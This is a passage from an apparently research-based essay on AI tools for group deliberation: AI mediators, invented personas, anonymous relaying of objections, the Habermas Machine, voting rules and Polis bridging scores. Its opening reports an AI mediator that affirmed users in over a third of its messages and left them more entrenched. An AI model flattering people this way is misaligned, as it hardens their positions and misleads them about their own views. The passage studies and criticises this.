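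Affirming remarks appeared in 36.6 per cent of the AI's messages and 18.9 per cent of the human mediators' messages. The AI's users also came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while the human mediators' clients came to see them as less important, by 0.36 points. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as entrenchment. People can care more about an issue such as quiet hours without becoming more certain that they are right, but either change could make them less willing to compromise. Bergen and Kraus don't report a significance test for the difference between these changes in importance, and the AI and the human mediators also differed in ways other than how often they affirmed people.

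A second model already checked each of the AI's messages before the student saw it, but it rejected only 2.6 per cent. Friendly remarks are harmless individually, so checking one message at a time can miss too many of them over a whole conversation. Bergen and Kraus therefore instructed the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" They also gave the checking model stricter criteria, and it intervened in 22.2 per cent of messages.

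With 22 new students, affirming remarks fell to 16.8 per cent, slightly below the human rate. But Bergen and Kraus report no importance ratings for this version, so it isn't clear whether less affirmation made people more flexible. The students' confidence in their ability to negotiate still rose, from 3.68 to 4.41 out of 5.

The increase is good for a hesitant member, who may now raise an objection they would have kept to themselves. But it may make a member who is already sure more persuasive without making them any more likely to be right. Neither study separated hesitant members from confident ones. Li and colleagues' results suggest that preparation needn't harden opinions on average, at least when the chatbot avoids praise and asks people to explain how a policy would work. An organiser could check by asking members how certain they are before and after they prepare.

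### Speaking for people who aren't there

Sometimes nobody in the room holds the missing view. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that transcribes a discussion and uses a language model to invent three people whom the decision might affect, each with background details such as occupation, income and political leaning. For each person, the tool then generates disagreements with what the group has said, points they would add and a question they might ask.

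Fulay and Roy tested a tool for raising missing views in a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and mostly already cared about the subject, so some views were likely to be missing. They worked in small groups for half an hour before a human facilitator introduced the tool. It often produced personas of small local business owners who worried about costs, and the students later recommended questions about costs and small businesses for an expert panel.

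Most students agreed that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability, but the tool may not have caused this, since there was no control group and the students had spent the day in other discussions too. The clearest result is therefore the questions, which visibly reflect the invented people's concerns.

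An invented person can't complain about being misrepresented. Fulay and Roy note that language models predict minority groups' opinions less accurately and can caricature them. One student warned that the tool might "stifle diverse voices" if organisers used it instead of inviting real people, and suggested that it raise missing points without attaching them to a character. That would avoid some false authority, but other students found that the characters' stories made the concerns feel real.

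An AI can also raise objections without claiming to represent anyone, as the devil's advocate in Córdova and colleagues' hiring trial did. Its instructions limited it to factual differences between the candidates and barred it from inventing ratings or saying which qualities mattered most. Such limits help keep an objection from becoming a recommendation. They are harder to apply to questions of values, where people often disagree about what matters most.

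### Passing on a junior member's objection

When a member holds the missing view but fears the consequences of saying so, the AI could say it for them. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, 2025) proposed a system in which a member sends the AI a private message, and the AI rewords it and posts it as its own opinion. This was meant to make dissenting members feel safer by hiding their identities.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in South Korea. In each of 24 groups, they randomly made one member the junior and the other three seniors, who could award the junior a bonus. The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Their instructions led seniors towards the safe choice and juniors towards the bold one, so each junior disagreed with three people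 who seemed to control part of the junior's pay.

Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. The AI posted its own objections every eight turns, usually as gentle questions. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI points to pass on. Only the junior knew about this option, and the AI's own objections were meant to keep the seniors from guessing that some points came from a person.

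| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI's own objections | AI also passes on the junior's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of making the decision | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI raised its own objections, juniors felt about as safe as they did without it, but less marginalised and more satisfied. An earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also found no significant rise in safety with an AI devil's advocate. But one junior in that study felt less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion".

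When the AI passed on the junior's points, juniors felt less safe and thought they had less influence, the opposite of the intended effect. They also typed more, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, so someone who measured only airtime might have judged the system a success. The increase in typing wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Interviews help to explain why. Some seniors ignored the AI because it was an AI. When they ignored the AI's own objections, the junior lost nothing personally, but when the AI had passed on a junior's point, the junior watched the group dismiss their opinion and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, then wait for its next turn. One complained that the AI had made their idea sound too formal.

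Only 12 juniors worked with each version of the AI, and the roles lasted for one session. In a workplace where open disagreement could get someone fired, anonymity might be worth these drawbacks. However, the AI didn't change who usually won, and the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time across the experiment.

Hiding the source also deprives the group of information. If an AI facilitator had presented Eve's remark about the bus as its own, nobody would have known to ask her how sure she was or where she had seen it. If the rewording had also dropped her hedge, she might have felt responsible for a claim she hadn't made.

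Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender preview, edit and approve the AI's wording and choose when it appears. They also suggest that everyone could reply briefly to an objection before the group votes, to address the seniors' habit of ignoring it. They tested neither idea. They also didn't test openly labelling a message as coming from an unnamed member, which people might take more seriously than an AI's opinion. With one junior and three seniors, everyone would guess who had sent it, but in a group of 12 with several junior members, the sender might stay anonymous.

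## Experiments with group statements drafted by AI

When an AI passes on a junior member's objection, the group can still ignore it. When an AI instead drafts a group statement, members write their opinions separately, so there is no live discussion to dominate. In the best-known experiments, the drafts gave the minority view at least as much weight as its share of the group. But the researchers compared members by which side they took, not by how confident they sounded, so it is less clear how well the drafts represent hesitant members.

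### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built and tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with 5,734 adults in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes and followed the same steps:

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private. The average was 65 words.
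2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the 16 drafts. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has several statements to show the group.
4. The members rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
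5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. Each member chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the prediction model on earlier participants' rankings. They tested which parts of the system mattered and found that the simulated vote in step 3 contributed most to producing statements that members endorsed. The system therefore relies heavily on correctly predicting each person's preferences from a short text.

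### The Schulze method

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. X has a direct win over Y if more members prefer X to Y than Y to X, and the strength of the win is the number of members who prefer X. X can also have an indirect win over Y through a chain of direct wins, such as X over Z and Z over Y. An indirect win is as strong as the weakest win in its chain. X ranks above Y if X's strongest win over Y, direct or indirect, is stronger than Y's strongest win over X. The winner is the statement that no other statement ranks above.

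Suppose seven residents rank three statements about their road. Statement A says to close it during school hours, B to close it for a six-month trial, and C to keep it open and add crossings.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the direct wins form a cycle. But A also has an indirect win over C, through B, with a strength of 5. C's win over A has a strength of only 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and therefore wins, because its direct win over B has a strength of 5, while B can beat A only through C, with a strength of 4.

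The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model may write the same compromise many times in slightly different words.

### Preferences and changes of opinion

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best, but they weren't professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

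A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

In three sets of groups without human mediators, members preferred the revised statement to the initial winning statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it only because they had put more work into it by then. To test this, the researchers had 50 more groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Members preferred the statements that used the critiques, so the critiques did improve the text as members judged it.

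Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. Average agreement rose by 6 to 9 points. It would rise by 8 points if one member joined the majority in one of every five five-person groups. Agreement didn't rise in another 75 groups, whose members read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement.

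Opinions converged in a similar way when members preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the procedure matters more than who writes the draft. The results were also similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people recruited to match the UK population.

Members can become less divided without becoming better informed. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and the researchers warn that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. If a confident member writes something false and nobody objects in a critique, the group may endorse it.

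### The weight of minority opinions

A system that looks for broad agreement could write only what most members think. To check for this, the researchers used a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for a plain "no" and those for a plain "yes", and recorded where each opinion and group statement fell along it. They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority.

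In a simplified example, opinions are scored from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the majority averages 0.8 and the minority 0.2. A statement at 0.62 lies 30 per cent of the way from the majority's average to the minority's, so the minority has a weight of 0.3.

In the experiments, the minority made up 29 per cent of the members on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. In a group of five, that is like a rise from about 1.5 members' worth of influence on the text to 1.8.

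The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority. If so, the minority's extra weight depends on dissenters stating their disagreement in their critiques. If a member disagrees but is too unsure to say so and writes "looks fine to me", the system has no objection to use in the revision.

The minority gained influence over the wording of the group statements, but members' own opinions moved, on balance, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

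The weights are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. An opinion's place on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in how members had rated their own positions. The line shows only how far a text is for or against a proposal, so the weight wouldn't change if a revised statement dropped a minority member's reason but kept the same overall balance.

### Confident and hesitant writers

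This procedure removes several advantages that a confident member would otherwise have. Nobody can interrupt or set the terms of the discussion with a firm opening speech, and nobody knows who the senior member is unless the text reveals it. Each member also has one vote, however strongly they feel.

But the way people write could still matter at three points. First, the drafting model processes all the opinions together, and one member may have written 200 words and another 10. If it gives more space to longer, more fluent or more definite texts, the drafts will favour their writers' views before anyone votes. Second, the prediction model then has to estimate each member's ranking, which is harder if the member wrote "I can see both sides". Third, a critique such as "delete the second sentence, it's wrong" is easier to act on than "I wonder if this is quite right".

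The members' real rankings offer some protection, because a hesitant writer can still put a bad statement last. But members rank only the few statements that survive the simulated vote. If the system predicted a member's preferences wrongly, it may already have eliminated the draft they would have liked best.

The Science article doesn't settle whether any of this happens. Its tests of length concern the group statements, and its analysis of fairness divides members into majority and minority. Hesitant members can be in either group, so treating the minority fairly doesn't guarantee that hesitant members are treated fairly.

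Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest several remedies for a prediction model that favours articulate people. The system could ask a member a clarifying question when its prediction of their vote is uncertain. It could show members its predictions and let them correct mistakes. It could also combine the rankings using a range of possible preferences for each member instead of a single best guess. An AI coach could help people put their views into words beforehand, although the experiments on preparation suggest that coaching may also make people care more about their own side.

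A fairly simple test for a bias towards confident writing is to take a real set of opinions, add hedges to one of them without changing its content, run the system many times with each version and compare the statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a related check, in which a contribution is removed and the text is generated again to see what changes. In the road example, a researcher could remove Eve's remark about the bus. If the statement stayed the same, her remark had no effect on it. If the original statement said "a bus for disabled passengers uses this road" and the new one did not, her remark did have an effect, but the model had presented her guess as a fact.

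### Guarantees for groups of members

A weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups, so it doesn't guarantee the minority any weight in a particular group. The Schulze method also gives the minority little protection, because a statement wins if it beats each of the others by even one vote, however much the rest of the group dislikes it.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. A model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If members see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects the insult. Its protection against vote-splitting hurts the minority here because the method treats the 99 neutral statements as one.

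Chooi and colleagues would rather give every coalition of members a veto in proportion to its size. They build on the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in the 1980s, and extend it to an unlimited number of possible statements. Let n be the number of members and T a coalition of them. The coalition blocks a statement a if there is a set of statements S such that every member of T prefers every statement in S to a, and

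μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

Here |T| is the number of members in the coalition, μ(S) is the probability that a newly drafted statement belongs to S, and ε is a small tolerance. The guarantee is that no coalition can block the chosen statement.

In a group of ten with ε set to zero, three members make up 30 per cent of the group, so they can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the possible statements to it. One member alone can block a statement if they prefer more than 90 per cent of the possible statements to it. In the insult example, 99 per cent of the statements are better for the minority than the insulting one, so any minority larger than 1 per cent of the group can block it.

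If the number of statements is unlimited and ε is zero, sometimes every statement can be blocked. For any ε above zero, some statements always survive, and together they make up at least a share ε of what the model would write. A simple way to find one is to draw a large number of statements, then repeatedly pick a member at random and remove the statement that member likes least, until one statement is left.

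The number of statements needed doesn't depend on how many members there are. The paper's formula gives about 10,800 for a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent certainty. No human could read that many, so a model would have to predict most of the choices.

A much smaller number may be enough in practice. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 invented people, write a statement for each and rank all 100 statements. They gave each voting rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then worked out the smallest ε at which no coalition of the full 100 could block the winner. A lower ε is better. The table shows the average ε for the three most polarising topics.

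| How the winner was chosen | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto-based rule | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Schulze method | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Most first choices | 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| At random | 0.061 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The Schulze method did worse than the veto-based rule, but only slightly in absolute terms. On abortion, the coalition with the strongest case against the Schulze winner exceeded the blocking threshold by about one percentage point on average. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes did worse than choosing one at random. However, the voters were simulated, and real people with grievances may be more sharply divided.

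*Generative social choice*, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects minorities by producing several statements instead of one. As Revel and Pénigaud (2025) explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, to represent n members with k statements, a model first drafts a statement meant to please a group of n/k members as much as possible. The system sets aside the n/k members who like it most and drafts the next statement for the rest, repeating until it has k statements.

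The result satisfies a form of *justified representation*. In its basic version, for n members and a final list of k statements, if at least n/k members approve of the same possible statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the list. With 100 members and five statements, this rule applies to any 20 people who agree on a statement, but it is met even if 19 of them like nothing on the list.

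Fish and colleagues' stricter version uses ratings and matches each member with one statement on the list. It requires that, for any rating threshold, no group of n/k members all rate some statement missing from the list at or above the threshold while all rating their own matched statements below it. The proof assumes that the models draft and predict well. In practice, the drafting model didn't respond properly to the group size in its instructions, so the researchers also had to generate drafts in other ways. Participants liked statements from a single direct request to a model about as much as those from the full method.

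Both guarantees protect blocs of members who want the same thing. Under Chooi and colleagues' rule, one person in a group of five has a meaningful veto, but one person in a town of 1,000 can block a statement only if they prefer more than 99.9 per cent of the alternatives to it. Justified representation does not protect someone who is alone in their view unless the list has as many statements as the group has members.

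The guarantees also depend on accurate rankings or ratings. If a model infers a hesitant member's preferences incorrectly, the guarantee protects those incorrect preferences. Neither rule requires a statement to mention anyone's doubts, so a statement that omits Eve's bus could satisfy both, as long as no large enough group prefers the alternatives.

(Polis and Community Notes, which the next section covers, take another approach and look for statements that opposing groups both like.)

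### Consensus as a goal

Some political theorists object to the aim of the Habermas Machine more than to its voting rule. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement such a system produces and how morally inclusive it is. According to Zaghouani, Volpe argues that the system is based on a misreading of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. On Volpe's reading, Habermas didn't think that people should steer a discussion towards consensus, and optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to each other. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the related criticism that the design narrows what counts as political and gives humans a secondary role.

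This matters for unsure members because a doubt is often a reason not to agree yet. A process that rewards agreement may treat the doubt as an obstacle and play it down.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can consist of things people accept for the purposes of the conversation without personally believing them, so it doesn't require a shared opinion. A group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, which gives them an agenda for their next discussion. People can also accept an outcome because the process was fair, even if they disagree with it. They add that the statements are non-binding proposals for people to criticise, change or reject. Tessler and colleagues first presented this reply in April 2025 and don't address Volpe by name.

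The reply is a good answer to the claim that the system must produce a false consensus, because nothing prevents the system from describing a disagreement. It is weaker on incentives. The system selects the drafts it expects members to rank highest, so it will choose a frank account of a dispute only if it expects members to prefer that to a pleasant compromise. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements.

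The reply also leaves out what people lose by not talking. Someone who is unsure can't ask another member what they meant. Tessler and colleagues accept that their procedure offers little chance to build trust or empathy, but point out that people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. Which matters more probably depends on why a member is hesitant. Private writing helps someone who fears what others will think, but someone who lacks information may need a conversation.

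### AI representatives for absent members

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) goes further and lets people stay out of the discussion altogether. On its public website, an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it has sufficient notes for. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements from all the agents. The Schulze method then picks the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out something it may have got wrong.

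No one can dominate the discussion live, because the humans never meet. But someone who is unsure now depends on an agent to say so, and agents seem to be bad at conveying what is particular to their users. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

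Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Similarity also doesn't directly show whether the agents dropped their users' doubts. Still, if the model's usual answer replaces what the user thinks, the user's indecision is likely to be among the first things lost.

Users rarely fix such mistakes. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been happy with what their agents wrote, but many may never have looked. When a user does correct an opinion, the correction affects the agent's future opinions but not similar ones it has already submitted.

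Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the opinions from ten discussions. Two language models rated how well each statement represented the users and how practical it was. The site's own method did best on representation, but the two models gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practicality. Statements produced by a single request for something specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement has to stay vague to please everyone, which supports the worry about blandness. But the models differed sharply on how representative the specific statements were. One chose them over a basic summary in 87 per cent of the clear comparisons and the other in only 26 per cent, so a specific statement may lose less support than it seems.

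An agent also can't have the doubts its user would have had during the discussion. People often become unsure when they hear something new, such as that a bus uses the road. An agent working from old notes could report only what its user thought before anyone mentioned the bus. It would have to ask the user whether the news changed their mind.

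## Ranking statements by agreement across opposed groups

The voting step in the Habermas Machine counts how many members prefer one statement to another, regardless of who they are. *Bridging-based ranking* also depends on who approves, and ranks a statement highly if people who usually disagree with each other like it. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call this pattern "diverse approval" and contrast it with social media feeds that promote whatever gets the most clicks and comments. Someone can approve of an opponent's post because they find it fair or useful and still reject its conclusion.

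This kind of ranking favors statements that both sides support, but it doesn't limit how much anyone says. If a participant writes 30 statements that appeal to both sides, they will rank high, while a quiet person's unpopular objection will rank low. Polis, the best-known software for this kind of ranking, restrains talkative people through other features. It limits statements to 140 characters, doesn't allow direct replies, and gives each participant one vote per statement.

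### How Polis scores a statement

Governments and campaign groups use Polis for public consultations, most famously Taiwan's 2015 consultation on how to regulate Uber. Participants submit statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, one at a time. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divides them into two to five groups.

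Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for the bridging score. Polis estimates the agreement rate in each group as

(1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

and multiplies the rates of all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 set the rate to one half when nobody has voted and stop one or two votes from producing an extreme result.

Suppose there are two groups, of 40 and 10 people, and everyone votes on statements X and Y.

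| | Group of 40 | Group of 10 | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 36 agree: 37/42 = 0.88 | 2 agree: 3/12 = 0.25 | 38 | 0.22 |
| Y | 26 agree: 27/42 = 0.64 | 7 agree: 8/12 = 0.67 | 33 | 0.43 |

Y ranks first although X has five more supporters, because support in the larger group can't make up for opposition in the smaller one. If none of the ten agreed with X, its score could not exceed 0.08, even if all 40 of the others agreed. This is deliberate. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, presents the score as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

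The formula can favour small groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement with 60 supporters across a group of 70 people and a group of 30. If 60 per cent of each group supports it, the product of the two rates is 0.36. If 30 people in each group support it, the product is 0.43, although most of the larger group does not support it. Remesh uses the lowest rate in any group instead of the product, so it ranks the statement higher in the first case.

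Remesh's rule, which ranks statements by their lowest rate of agreement in any group, can put a statement first when almost nobody supports it. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans who all agree with each other and 100 Democrats who do the same, except that one Republican and one Democrat agree with each other on a few issues. A statement that only those two support has a lowest rate of 1 per cent and ranks first, because a statement that all of one party and none of the other supports has a lowest rate of zero. Polis's formula happens to avoid this, because it gives the statement with two supporters 0.0004 and the one-party statement 0.01. Anyone using the lowest rate needs to require a minimum level of support too.

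### How Polis counts unsure voters

Polis participants who are unsure about a statement can press "Pass / Unsure". Gelauff (2026) analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse*. The median participant passed on 9.5 per cent of statements, and one in ten passed on 47 per cent or more.

Polis counts passes differently on its map and in its agreement rate. On the map, an agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. But in the agreement rate, a pass counts as a vote that isn't an agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. This follows from the Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments*, which defines the number of votes as the number of people who vote on the statement "at all" and lists passing as one of the ways to vote.

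In the example, Y scores 0.43 whether the three other members of the small group disagree or pass. If those three had never seen Y, the group's rate would be 8/9 and the score 0.57. An unsure participant who honestly passes on a statement therefore lowers its score more than one who leaves before seeing it.

Passes also affect which statements people see. Polis picks the next statement partly at random, but gives some a better chance than others. Apart from a bonus for new statements and another for statements that divide people, the weight is

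[(1 − p) × a]²

where p is (1 + passes) / (2 + votes) and a is (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes). If the first five voters all disagree with a statement, p and a are both 1/7 and the weight is (6/49)². If all five pass, p is 6/7 and the weight is (1/49)². Other things being equal, the statement that left people unsure is 36 times less likely to come up next than the one that everybody rejected.

This could bury the facts that only one person knows. If Eve's town put the road closure to a Polis vote and she wrote "A bus for disabled passengers uses this road", most people would have no idea whether it was true. If the first few voters passed, hardly anyone else might see the statement, including the passengers who could confirm it. (From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement an equal chance, so early passes didn't have this effect.)

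However, a pass doesn't always express doubt about the issue. Gelauff found that statements organisers later removed had drawn 6.7 percentage points more passes than comparable ones, perhaps because they were confusing or off topic. Leaving passes out of the rate would also be a problem, because a statement with two agreements and eight passes would then have a rate of 3/4. Showing the number of passes separately would be more informative, because organisers could then tell a statement people reject from one they can't judge.

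### How Community Notes separates approval from viewpoint

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, does without groups. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe the model that decides this:

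predicted rating = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

- μ is the overall mean, or how favourable ratings are in general.
- i_p is the rater term, or how favourably person p rates notes in general.
- i_s is the note term, or how favourably people rate note s whatever their viewpoint.
- f_p and f_s are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

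The software searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings people have given, with a penalty for large values. It receives no information about anyone's politics.

Suppose one rater has a viewpoint of +1 and another has −1. If only the first likes a note, the model can fit this by giving the note a viewpoint of 0.8. The product of the rater's and note's viewpoints is then 0.8 for the first rater and −0.8 for the second, and the note term can stay at zero. If both like the note, any viewpoint that raises the prediction for one rater lowers it for the other, so the model has to raise the note term instead. Another thousand favourable ratings from the first rater's side would add little to the note term, since the product already accounts for them.

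The rater term corrects for people who approve of everything. Someone who marks every note as helpful gets a high rater term, so the model predicts their approval, and that approval provides almost no information about a note. Approval from someone who seldom gives it counts for more. Koriat's common scale for confidence ratings made a similar correction. Polis's bridging score doesn't, so an agreement from someone who agrees with everything counts in full.

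The model may also exaggerate how divided people are. According to Revel and Pénigaud, Max Nickel and Smitha Milli observed that the fitting procedure seems to produce two opposed camps even when the ratings contain none. In that case, approval from "both sides" would mean less than it appears to.

The equation has no term for the author. A note by a language model would therefore need the same ratings as a note by a person, and sounding authoritative would help it only if this impressed raters on both sides. But a program can write thousands of notes, far more than a volunteer can, so automated authors could end up writing most of the notes that people see, even if each note has to pass a strict test.

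### Who writes the statements

Only submitted statements can be ranked, and most people submit none. Of the 113,257 participants with usable records in Gelauff's analysis, 15.8 per cent wrote at least one statement. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, about 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants wrote all of the almost 200 statements. Under any ranking rule, people who write more statements have more chances of writing a top-ranked one.

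Polis also automatically records each statement's author as agreeing with it. This has little effect when hundreds of people vote, but more when a statement has only a few votes. The recorded agreement can also be wrong. Gelauff predicted authors' opinions from their other votes, and in 18.5 per cent of the cases where this was possible, the author seemed more likely to disagree with the statement than to agree. People may submit a view they have heard, or one they want to see voted down.

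Organisers also have a large influence. The median organiser wrote 23 statements before the vote opened, and in about half of the conversations participants' statements appeared only after the organiser approved them. Requiring approval can restrain people who repeat themselves. In Taiwan, moderators rather than the bridging score limited repetition. They removed unclear, irrelevant and duplicate statements, which left 98.

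Statements written early also have an advantage. Polis gives new statements a better chance of appearing, but only 8.5 per cent of participants came back for a second session, so most early voters never saw what later participants wrote. The smoothing also lowers the scores of popular statements with few votes. A statement that all 30 voters in a group support has a rate of 31/32, or 0.97, while one with only three voters, all in support, has a rate of 4/5, or 0.8.

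Assertive wording could raise or lower a statement's support across opposed groups. In the Uber consultation, opponents of Uber tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Harsh wording can therefore reduce a statement's support from the other side. This is a point in favour of bridging, but a polite statement can still sound far too certain. None of these studies compared a firm and a hedged version of the same statement, although Polis would make this easy to test.

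Broad support doesn't make a statement fair. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and a statement hostile to that minority would then win strong support from both sides. On Polis, the minority can block such a statement only if the software identifies its members as a separate group.

### Do bland statements win?

Ovadya and Thorburn also warn that a bridging system might promote puppy videos, which nearly everyone likes but which do not improve political understanding. The equivalent in a consultation is a statement such as "The town should be a good place to live".

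Low and colleagues found a trade-off between how representative and how practical AI-written statements are, which is some evidence for this worry. But Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested whether ambiguous statements attract broader support and found that they didn't (*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*).

Dong and colleagues count a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would permit. GPT-5 generated test cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each one while role-playing people with different backgrounds. If a share x of these simulated people think a statement permits a case, the disagreement is 4x(1 − x). It is 1 when they split evenly, 0.36 when they split nine to one and 0 when they all agree. A statement's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all the cases.

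In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements didn't gain broader support, although the researchers had expected ambiguity to help people compromise by postponing their disputes. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

This only partly answers the worry about blandness, because a statement can be clear but trivial, such as "The council should repaint the zebra crossing", and the measure wouldn't detect this. The simulated judgements also matched those of real people in only one subject area, university rules on speech. The two results may differ because a model drafting text meant to please everyone is more likely to be vague than a citizen making a point in 140 characters.

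In 2024, Konya and colleagues ran an online process that produced specific demands supported by both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. About 120 people took part in the final joint phase. The researchers used both the lowest-rate rule and the Community Notes model to select participants' statements, had GPT-4 combine these into clearer ones, and asked representatives of all sides to review the results. Everyone then voted on the final wording. At least 90 per cent of each side supported five demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Agreement would have been harder to find in the general population, because these participants had already chosen to work for peace.

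Participants in that process also ranked the final statements, which separates the statements that matter to them from those they merely don't mind. Small and colleagues have considered letting Polis users mark statements as important for the same reason. Another option, used in generative social choice, is to choose several statements instead of one. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) proposes a method for selecting a diverse set of opinions with guaranteed proportional representation. People may prefer this approach. In a randomised trial by Venkat, cited by Gelauff, participants felt better represented by a summary from a method based on voting theory than by one from Polis.

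### Bridging scores in a group of five

An AI facilitator could use a bridging score to decide which point to raise next. Good human facilitators do something similar when they notice two people who have argued all evening nod at the same remark. But the AI shouldn't simply run Polis on a small group. Small and colleagues say the method needs at least dozens of people, although they have heard of a group of Dungeons & Dragons players who used it successfully.

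The main problem is how Polis groups participants. It looks for at least two groups, even if everyone holds much the same opinions. The groups can be unstable in large conversations too. When Gelauff regrouped participants using only the final votes, the number of groups matched Polis's result in 70 of 112 conversations.

With five people, moving one person to the other group can reverse the ranking. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree with "Close the road during school hours", while Chloe, Dev and Eve agree with "Check the bus routes first". Everyone else disagrees. Chloe agrees with both statements, so the software could put her in either group.

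| | Chloe grouped with Dev and Eve | Chloe grouped with Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Close the road during school hours | 3/4 × 2/5 = 0.30 | 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.20 |
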